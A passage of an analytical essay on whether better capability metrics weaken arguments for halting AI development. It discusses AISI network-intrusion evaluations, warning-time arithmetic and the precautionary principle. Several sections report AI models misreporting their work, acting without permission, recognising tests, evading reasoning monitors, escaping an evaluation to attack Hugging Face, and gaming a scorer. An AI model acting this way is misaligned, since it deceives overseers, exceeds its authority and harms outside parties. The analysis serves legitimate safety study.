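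Other harms come in degrees. In an invented example, criminals send a million fraudulent messages, and successive models raise the share of recipients who pay from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The number of victims rises from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. There is no threshold below which the model is harmless, and the first thousand victims are early evidence of what better models will do. The biased and toxic outputs that Ganguli and colleagues measured also grew smoothly with model size. Ng is right that harms of this kind will be visible early, but only after people have been hurt. Each increase may also look too small to justify a drastic response.

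### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Computer intrusion has features of both kinds of harm. It is also one of the few dangerous abilities for which a public body has published both a pass-or-fail score and a partial score from the same attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take control of the whole network, a model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

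According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The best completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30 percent, while the best average progress rose from half of the steps to about two thirds.

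A simple calculation illustrates how the two scores are related. Assume that a model has the same chance p of succeeding at every step, that the steps are independent, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Then

chance of completing the attack = p^32

average steps completed = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of no completion in 10 attempts |
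|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | under 0.1% |

A model at 90 percent would probably fail all ten attempts, and a tester who looked only at completions might conclude that it was harmless. But if it could try 20 times without anyone stopping it, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can easily repeat an attempt could therefore use the model to do harm while its pass-or-fail score still looks like zero. The average number of steps completed would have shown the model's progress.

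These figures are illustrative and don't describe the real models. Under the same assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps should complete the attack about 22 percent of the time, and one that averages 22 steps should complete it 46 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed three. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but we would also expect these results if some later steps are much harder than the rest.

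Steps of unequal difficulty are a serious problem for anyone who wants a warning. A model that always completes the first 16 steps and always fails the 17th averages 16 completed steps, and so does a model with a 95.3 percent chance of success at every step. Yet the second model finishes the attack more than a fifth of the time, while the first never does. The first model's score could also rise suddenly. If its successor solves step 17 and can reliably complete the remaining steps, the average will jump from 16 to 32, and the partial-credit curve will be as abrupt as the exact-match curve.

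AISI had this kind of problem with its other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the network, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack the industrial part.

The steps aren't independent either. A model can retry a failed step, and what it learns at one step may help it later. How far it gets also depends on how much text it is allowed to process in an attempt. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A model therefore has no single success rate per step, and a test with a low token limit can miss an ability that an attacker who can pay for more tokens would get from it.

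Someone who followed the average number of steps would have known that models were getting closer to completing the attack, but could not have inferred from an average of 16 whether completion was one model away or several. The next model completed the attack, and performance improved further before another release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

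Whether this counts as a warning depends on whose network is at risk. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The result may be an early sign for a bank with a good security team, but the model had already reached a dangerous level for a small firm with out-of-date software. An intruder can also do harm without completing all 32 steps, for example by copying confidential files and leaving.

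### Warning time depends on the gaps between models

Even a perfectly smooth ability gives no warning if nobody builds and tests a model while the ability is partway there. Let w be the factor by which training compute increases between the first reliable sign of a dangerous ability and the level at which it can do serious harm. Let each new model use k times as much compute as the last. On a logarithmic axis, the transition has a width of ln w and the models are ln k apart, so

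number of models inside the transition ≈ ln w / ln k

Suppose an ability goes from its first sign to a dangerous level over a fourfold increase in compute (w = 4), and each new model uses five times as much compute as the last (k = 5). At most one model can fall inside that transition, and there may be none. For example, the current model might use 1 unit of compute, with the first sign appearing at 1.1 units and the dangerous level at 4.4. The current model then shows no sign of the ability, and the next one, at 5 units, is already dangerous, even though the ability improved smoothly with compute. If the transition is equally likely to begin anywhere between two models on a logarithmic compute axis, an average of 0.86 models will fall inside it, so about one transition in seven will contain none.

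The spacing between real models varies. As Wei notes, the sizes of Google's PaLM models differed by a factor of about 8 and those of its LaMDA models by a factor of about 2. If compute increased by the same factors, the formula would give these results for a narrow transition and a wide one:

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 4 | 2.0 models | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| w = 100 | 6.6 models | 2.9 | 2.2 |

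The 2023 critique has the most practical value for safety as a source of earlier warning. A continuous metric may reveal the first sign of a dangerous ability much earlier, which makes w larger, though it can't change the point at which the ability becomes dangerous. Suppose that exact match stays at zero until compute is within a factor of 4 of the dangerous level, while a partial score starts to rise when compute is within a factor of 100. If each model uses five times the compute of the last, researchers who use the partial score get about two more models of warning. The extra warning helps only if they recognise that the rising score is leading towards something dangerous.

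Smaller steps between models make it more likely that someone tests a model during a transition, but don't make the transition last longer. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold each year, a transition with a w of 4 lasts about ten months, whether developers take one large step or several small ones. Developers can get some of the same benefit by testing checkpoints during a long training run, provided they are willing to interrupt the run if they find something.

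Ten months of warning is useful only if safeguards take less time to build. It may also be an overestimate, since better post-training or a larger budget for each attempt can move a model through part of the transition without more initial training compute.

Estimates of how much time is available to prepare can shrink quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A defender preparing for tasks eight times as long, which is three doublings, would have expected 24 months under the first estimate and about 14 under the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off departure from the trend or the start of a faster one.

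Both models also succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, so AISI could no longer estimate their limits with any precision. A graded score gives no further warning once models reach the top of it. AISI has begun to build harder tests that include active defences.

### What happened when a model became more deceptive

Ng chose deception as his example of a harm we would see coming, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a fair test of his forecast. On 28 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had found in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to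 use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the change and planned to investigate.

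Much of this fits Ng's forecast. The deception was fairly mild, researchers found it by testing, and the company kept the model from the public. Inaccurate reports about completed work are far from the science-fiction scenarios he dismissed, and press accounts of the tests do not establish that the model intended to mislead anyone.

The forecast of "plenty of time" was less accurate. OpenAI announced its decision a few weeks at most before the planned launch, and the tests required a trained model. They therefore gave warning before release but not before training, the stage a halt would stop. OpenAI also had little time for a remedy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it withdrew the earlier model.

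The episode also doesn't support the idea that a gradual trend would reveal the problem in advance. OpenAI had reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That isn't quite a measure of deception, but anyone extending the trend would have expected the next model to behave at least as well. Wei had pointed out that scores on some tasks get worse over several model sizes before they suddenly improve, and a bad tendency may reverse direction in the same way. OpenAI found the problem by testing GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

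In another case that year, testing led to harm. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ng's condition that developers keep testing assumes that a test reveals a dangerous ability before it can hurt anyone outside, but this test gave Hugging Face no warning.

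Deception is also harder to measure than arithmetic, because a model that gets better at deceiving may deceive less often on tests if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misreports its work 20 percent of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. Testers will measure a rate of 10 percent. If its successor misreports 30 percent of the time in ordinary use but recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 6 percent even though the rate in ordinary use has risen by half.

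The numbers are invented, but the concern is real. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

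OpenAI's earlier findings about evasion were more limited. It reported that GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mostly when researchers had instructed it to, which is stronger evidence that the model can evade monitors than that it tends to. OpenAI also reported seeing no evidence of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. In September, it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

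Ng caught his children deceiving him because they were bad at it. Developers can expect to catch clumsy deception by an AI system in the same way, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. To get a warning of more skilful deception, they would need a measure that works even when the model notices the test.

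## Which arguments for halting need capabilities to be unforecastable?

Only one of the four main arguments for halting AI development, that a dangerous ability could take us by surprise, needs such abilities to be unforecastable. The other three are that we have no reliable odds for a catastrophe, that abilities are growing faster than safeguards, and that the danger is already foreseeable. People who call for restraint often combine these arguments, so if a critique defeats one, the others may still support their conclusion.

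### The argument from surprise

The 2023 pause letter hinted at the argument that developers should halt because nobody can forecast a dangerous ability, so safeguards can't be ready for it. This justifies stopping before training only if safeguards take longer to build than the time between training a model and serious harm. Otherwise, developers could train the model, test it and prepare safeguards then. A halt on these grounds would last until developers could make reliable forecasts.

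In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, has a related worry that as AI systems surpass people at more tasks, it becomes harder to know exactly how capable they are. His reasoning, as Kumari (2026) explains in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, is that developers grow these systems through training more than they design them, so researchers can study single mechanisms without being able to explain the whole system. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua adds that researchers regard large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

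Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, but he does not ask for a halt. In his essay, he also confidently forecasts that the next few years will bring advances at least as large as the last few if development continues on its current path. He can hold both views because a trend in overall progress doesn't show what a particular system will be able to do, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

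Even if the metric critique is right about every reported jump, the argument from surprise would survive, because a smooth curve can still be hard to extend. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test is dangerous. A developer releases a model every six months, and the last three scored 9, 13 and 20. If the score keeps growing by about half each time, it will pass 60 within 18 months. If it rises by 5 or 6 points each time, it will take about four years. Safeguards that need two years to build would be too late in the first case and well ahead of time in the second. The developer has a reason to start work on them, but can't tell from the curve when they will be needed.

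The argument also can't rest on sharpness alone, since developers can prepare for a steep jump that they can forecast. Showing that capabilities don't jump sharply is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to defeat the argument. The metric critique affects it only indirectly, by suggesting metrics that might be easier to extrapolate.

Developers could defeat this argument by reliably forecasting that no model trained with less than a certain amount of compute will have a given ability, even after others fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. They would not need to predict an exact date or score, but they would need the forecast early enough to build safeguards before the ability appears. The experiments with hints come closest to such a forecast, though not yet for dangerous abilities.

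The limit would also have to hold for every dangerous ability. If there are 20 such abilities, each forecast is 95 percent reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 forecasts are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent reliability, it is about 82 percent. Dangerous abilities that nobody has listed would have no forecast.

Another objection to the argument, unrelated to metrics, is that some safeguards protect against many abilities at once. A developer who tests a new model on an isolated network doesn't have to know which dangerous abilities it may have. If such safeguards worked well enough, unexpected abilities would matter less. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 is a reason to doubt that they work well enough yet.

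### The argument from precaution

Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management researchers at McGill University, argue in Down To Earth (2026) that a slowdown in AI doesn't require anyone to know what will happen, only to consider what could. They compare this to buying insurance without knowing whether a house will flood.

The comparison with flood insurance is slightly off, because insurers know roughly how often houses flood and can set a premium even though homeowners can't predict a flood. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A case for precaution in AI therefore needs a rule for making decisions when even the odds are unknown.

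Philosophers and lawyers discuss such rules under the name of the precautionary principle, which covers several ideas. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes a rule for choosing a policy, a general constraint on how governments make policy, and a principle about what to believe. An argument for a halt needs the first of these, a rule that specifies when precaution is required, as Carter and Peterson describe it. A milder principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, would allow a halt without requiring one.

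"A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, proposes a rule of the required kind. Gardiner based it on John Rawls's account of maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually far too cautious, since someone who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to choices that meet certain conditions. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) calls his paper seminal and notes growing support for such a principle in dealing with possible catastrophes.

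Applied to AI, his conditions give this argument:

1. Continued scaling has possible outcomes that we could hardly accept.
2. These outcomes are realistic, not just imaginable.
3. Nobody has reliable probabilities for them, or people have good reason to distrust the probabilities on offer.
4. We care relatively little about what scaling could add to the minimum that a halt would guarantee.
5. So we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is a halt.

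Some invented values show how much depends on the missing probabilities:

| | If scaling is safe | If scaling is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 |

If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of continuing is 100 − 1,100p. This is greater than 20, the value of halting, when p is below about 7 percent. Someone who trusted an estimate of 2 percent would therefore continue, and someone who trusted one of 20 percent would halt. Under maximin, one would halt without needing any estimate, because 20 is better than −1,000.

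Real estimates fall on both sides of such a line. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says experts disagree about whether the chance that AI will destroy civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent. He adds that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. His comparison works because engineers rarely let anyone use a bridge with even a 2 percent chance of collapse. But if everyone accepts that a 2 percent risk is too high, ordinary risk assessment is enough to justify halting, without Gardiner's principle.

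The condition about gains is the easiest to dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in continuing, but he also writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. People in that position care a great deal about the difference between 100 and 20 in the table. Someone who thinks everyone could die may still care much less about that difference than about preventing those deaths, which is the comparison Gardiner's principle requires.

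### Do better metrics supply the missing probabilities?

If the critique made reliable forecasts possible, it would weaken the argument from precaution. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* explains that people generally take the principle to apply where nobody can assign probabilities, not where precise predictions are available. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, similarly defends it as a rule for situations where cost–benefit analysis gives no answer. With reliable probabilities, we could compare costs and benefits instead, and that comparison might or might not favour a halt.

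But a metric gives a test score, and several uncertain steps lie between a score and a catastrophe. In simplified form,

chance of catastrophe = A × U × F

where A is the chance that a model gains a dangerous ability, U is the chance that the model or a person then uses it in a way that could be catastrophic, and F is the chance that safeguards fail to prevent the result. Better forecasting narrows the range for A. It does little for U, which depends on what people and models choose to do, or for F.

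If A lies between 10 and 90 percent and U × F lies between 0.1 and 30 percent, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.01 and 27 percent. Suppose researchers then find a continuous metric that narrows A to between 50 and 60 percent. The chance of catastrophe is still between 0.05 and 18 percent. That range includes values on both sides of the example's 7 percent threshold, so the better estimate of A doesn't settle the decision.

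Evidence about the other quantities is hard to collect. Researchers can count cases of small harms such as fraud and calculate a rate, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to reason from a theory of how it would happen. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) reported that experts had no consensus on how extreme risks from AI arise. Collecting this evidence may become easier as models become better subjects for research, but that is a different project from finding a better metric for arithmetic.

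The critique can even help the argument from precaution. Hopster observes that scholars on both sides seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. A critic can easily dismiss an attack as far-fetched if no model has come close to carrying it out, but this is harder once partial scores show successive models completing more of it. A good continuous metric thus makes it easier to show that a threat is realistic while leaving the probability of catastrophe largely unknown, and both help meet Gardiner's conditions.

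According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, supporters of precaution also often point to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. On this view, the danger comes more from waiting for certainty after a warning than from having no warning. Better metrics would provide more warnings, but people would still have to act on them.

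### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that rules out any activity that might cause serious harm also rules out the precautions against it. The principle then forbids everything and gives no guidance. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they look at one danger and ignore the others.

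Someone who considered only the worst outcomes of an AI halt could use the precautionary principle to forbid it. A halt could delay medical treatments that would save many lives. If only careful companies halted, careless ones might overtake them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as saying that the main remaining reason to scale AI is to defend against cyberattacks by other scaled-up AI.

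Daniel Steel, a philosopher who has defended the principle against Sunstein, replies that precautions must be proportionate. He divides this requirement into two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Anyone applying the principle has to decide how serious a harm must be and how good the evidence must be, then use the same standard to judge both taking the precaution and not taking it. Under the efficiency test, they should choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

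Whether a halt passes the consistency test depends on which harms count and on the kind of halt. If any large loss of life counts, delaying treatments might qualify, and the principle would then rule out both scaling and halting. If only human extinction or something comparable counts, delayed treatments don't qualify, but a halt by one company alone still might, since it could let a less careful developer take the lead and cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. That objection is much weaker against a verified halt by all the leading developers, although enforcing one might be dangerous too.

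Steel's reply therefore answers Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids everything, but it doesn't show that the principle requires a halt. The efficiency test makes a halt even harder to justify. If slower development with strict testing would prevent the catastrophe, a halt would sacrifice more than necessary, so advocates of a halt need to show that milder measures would fail.

Sunstein's point about neglected risks also remains useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for building the means to restrain AI while accepting that the trade-offs may count against some real restrictions when the time comes. The essay reaches that judgement by weighing alternatives, as Sunstein asks. This reasoning does not depend on the shape of a performance curve.

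### The argument from pace

A system can become dangerous on a schedule that everyone predicted, if nobody prepares for it in time. The argument from pace uses this possibility:

1. The dangerous capabilities of AI are growing faster than the safeguards against them.
2. If this continues, AI systems will be able to do serious harm that existing safeguards can't prevent.
3. Slowing the growth of capabilities would slow the safeguards less, or not at all.
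4. So developers should slow down until safeguards can keep up.

Suppose, for illustration, that we could measure capabilities and safeguards in the same units, and that both grow exponentially. Then

capabilities / safeguards = R × 2^(t/a − t/b)

where R is the ratio today, t is the time in months, and a and b are the months that capabilities and safeguards take to double. Let R be 1, with capabilities doubling every 4 months and safeguards every 8. After two years, the possible policies give these results:

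| Policy | Capabilities | Safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Capabilities double every 8 months | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Halt | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |

In the first row, both curves are smooth and anyone can forecast them exactly, yet the gap between them keeps widening. The metric critique therefore doesn't affect the argument. An accurate forecast helps people anticipate the problem, but they still need to build safeguards faster or slow capabilities down.

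The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" makes a modest version of the case. Mowshowitz gives the full text and reports 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki. The signatories fear that automated AI research could accelerate development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political means to control the pace of development.

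The signatories do not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. They want the option of slowing down, which people can support whether or not they think it is time to use it.

The letter's signatories do write that it's hard to predict exactly how much automated research will speed up progress. But they are uncertain about the rate of overall progress, not the scale at which a single ability appears, and although this uncertainty adds to their case, the case doesn't depend on it. If they knew that progress would double in speed next year, they would have at least as much reason to prepare.

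Amodei went further in September and said that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

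Amodei uses that forecast as a reason for urgency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he similarly contrasts fast technical progress with slow political institutions, and notes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His argument from pace would be weaker if nobody could foresee where the trend was heading, so better forecasting supports arguments of this kind.

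Amodei rejects a halt in both of his pacing essays. In the first he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the second he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

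The argument from pace supports a halt only if no slower pace is slow enough. In the example, it is enough to slow the growth of capabilities to match that of safeguards. If safeguards weren't improving at all, any growth in capabilities would widen the gap, and only a halt would hold it steady. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, comes close to this concern when he writes that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But researchers may still be making progress on a problem they haven't solved.

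The argument also depends on safeguards improving while capabilities stand still or slow down. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause failed on this point. The models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He believes today's models are different, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

If Amodei is right that existing models offer an almost endless supply of lessons, advocates of a halt can use his point. Researchers wouldn't urgently need new models to study, and safeguards could keep improving during a halt, as in the last row of the table. His remaining objections concern rival states and lost benefits.

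### The argument from foreseen danger

Soares thinks the July letter is too mild for a different reason. He doubts that security measures and oversight could contain machines that improve their own intelligence, so more time to develop them wouldn't solve the problem. With Eliezer Yudkowsky, he made the full case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. If scaling continues, developers will eventually build systems far more capable than people.
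2. With present methods, developers can't choose what such a system will want, or control it once it exists.
3. A far more capable system that wants something else would almost certainly destroy us in pursuing it.
4. So developers should halt before they build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards behaviour without letting developers choose the motives behind it. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured humans who had children, yet humans later invented contraception. They also argue that developers couldn't learn from the first serious failure with a superhuman system, because nobody would survive it.

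They expect catastrophe if scaling continues. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones, and consider the date and details hard to predict. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster has little idea of the moves to come but a very good idea of who will win. This argument depends on confidence about where scaling leads, not on any dangerous ability arriving suddenly or without warning.

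The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute organised, is a shorter call for a similar policy. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that leading companies aim to build it within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

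One signatory emphasised in Asia Times that the statement is a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The ban is still a halt in the sense used here, because it would end once its conditions were met. Signatories don't have to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is almost certain. Some may just think companies should show a technology is safe before building it, which is closer to the argument from precaution.

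Predictability strengthens the argument from foreseen danger because foreseen harm is harder to excuse. Courts consider whether a harm was foreseeable when they decide negligence cases, and most people judge a person who ignored a known danger more harshly than one who couldn't have known. Suppose a developer's own scaling curves predict that its next model will be able to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. If the developer trains the model anyway, without safeguards, and someone uses it to make such a weapon, the developer can't say the ability emerged unexpectedly. If Schaeffer is right that we should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming, developers who build it unprepared won't have that excuse either.

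Steady, predictable progress supports the first premise, that developers will eventually build systems more capable than people. But it does not show whether anyone can control them, which is the real dispute. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A better metric for coding or mathematics would not show which of them is right.

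Predictability can also support the case against an immediate halt. If developers could forecast exactly which model would be too dangerous to control, they could continue until just before it and collect the benefits in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop well short of that point because nobody knows where it is. Their case for stopping now therefore depends partly on unforecastability, though their case against ever building superintelligence with present methods does not. Reliable forecasts would weaken the case for stopping now, provided that developers would actually stop before the dangerous model.

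### What models can do and what they will do

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied abilities such as arithmetic, but several of the arguments for a halt are at least as much about what models will choose to do as about what they can do. Two models may both be able to break into a computer network and have the same score on every test of hacking ability, yet one may never attempt a break-in without instructions, while the other may do it whenever that helps it finish a task.

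OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can have been surprised that they could hack. The failure was that they used this ability on companies outside the test. According to Blanchette and Vaast, the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked and find ways to fool it. A perfect forecast of their scores would not have predicted the attack. Amodei also separates capability from motives when he worries about a group of agents that is more capable but has no worse motives.

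Researchers could look for a continuous metric of such tendencies, for instance how often a model exceeds its permissions. The critique's point that a score of zero may hide a small and growing number would apply here too. But a model may recognise the test, which is also a difficulty in measuring deception. One signatory of the July letter, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, says that we can test whether an AI system behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

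This gap matters more for some arguments than for others. When the danger is misuse, a person supplies the harmful intention, so knowing what the model can do may be enough to assess the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a system itself would pursue, so evidence about abilities barely affects their central claim.

| Argument | Premise at stake | Effect of the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Nobody can forecast a dangerous ability before training. | Removing the jumps is not enough. The argument fails if better metrics also yield reliable forecasts, made early enough to prepare. |
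| Precaution | Nobody has reliable probabilities of catastrophe. | Little, because metrics supply test scores. They may also help to show that a threat is realistic. |
| Pace | Dangerous capabilities are growing faster than safeguards. | None on the reasoning. Better metrics would make it easier to track capabilities, but not safeguards. |
| Foreseen danger | Continued scaling will lead to systems that nobody can control. | Steady progress supports the claim that very capable systems are coming, and makes harm from them harder to excuse. The critique has no bearing on whether anyone can control them. |

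## If capabilities are only poorly measured, should developers measure better or stop?

Developers have a duty to measure better, because they can't plead surprise at a dangerous ability that a better test could have revealed. Whether they must also stop training larger models in the meantime depends on whether they could undo a mistake, how much would be lost by waiting, and whether researchers need the larger models to develop better measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers keep scaling up to an agreed limit, then stop until they could monitor their systems better.

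### When ignorance is a fault

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed this kind of responsibility in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby more oxygen than it needs and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant of the danger when he later chooses the treatment.

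Most people would blame the doctor, but it is hard to say exactly what for. He turned up the oxygen to help, and a colleague who skipped the same journal issue but had no such patient was just as careless. Smith found it difficult to justify blaming the doctor for the treatment as well as for not reading the issue. The distinction matters little in practice for an AI developer, since on either view the fault begins with the failure to look.

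The metric critique makes this kind of fault easier to commit. Before 2023, a laboratory whose small models scored zero on a hundred questions could reasonably say that it had seen no sign of an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that asking more questions or giving partial credit may reveal the sign with little extra effort. A laboratory that still relies on a hundred pass-or-fail questions is now like Smith's doctor, ignorant of something it could easily have checked. The critique may weaken one argument for a halt, but it also leaves developers with less excuse for missing early signs of an ability.

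The philosopher Gideon Rosen later set a more demanding standard in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004). He argued that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier time when they knew they ought to find out more and didn't. If the doctor let his journals pile up without ever thinking he ought to read them, Rosen's standard may excuse him. Negligence law is stricter, because courts ask what a careful person would have known.

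AI developers would find it hard to escape blame even by Rosen's standard. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects OpenAI's coming models to gain further important abilities, but he says the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A company that publishes such a warning knows it ought to look harder for those abilities.

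Developers have no journal to read, though, about an ability that nobody has thought of. A developer isn't at fault for lacking a test that no one knows how to write, but it may be at fault for how it acts without one, just as we would blame a driver for driving fast in fog. Smith's kind of fault therefore supports a duty to measure, while the case for stopping has to rest on ignorance that developers recognise and can't yet remedy.

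### Measure while scaling, or stop until the measures work

OpenAI, for example, reports how much AI speeds up its own research while it continues to scale. *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The company thinks the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish such figures.

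Outsiders disagree about what figures of this kind show. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts and benchmarks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, because an agent that doubles its score on a set of tasks from 23 to 46 percent still falls well short of 80 percent. If Naam is right, a developer that halted because of the popular charts might be stopping too soon.

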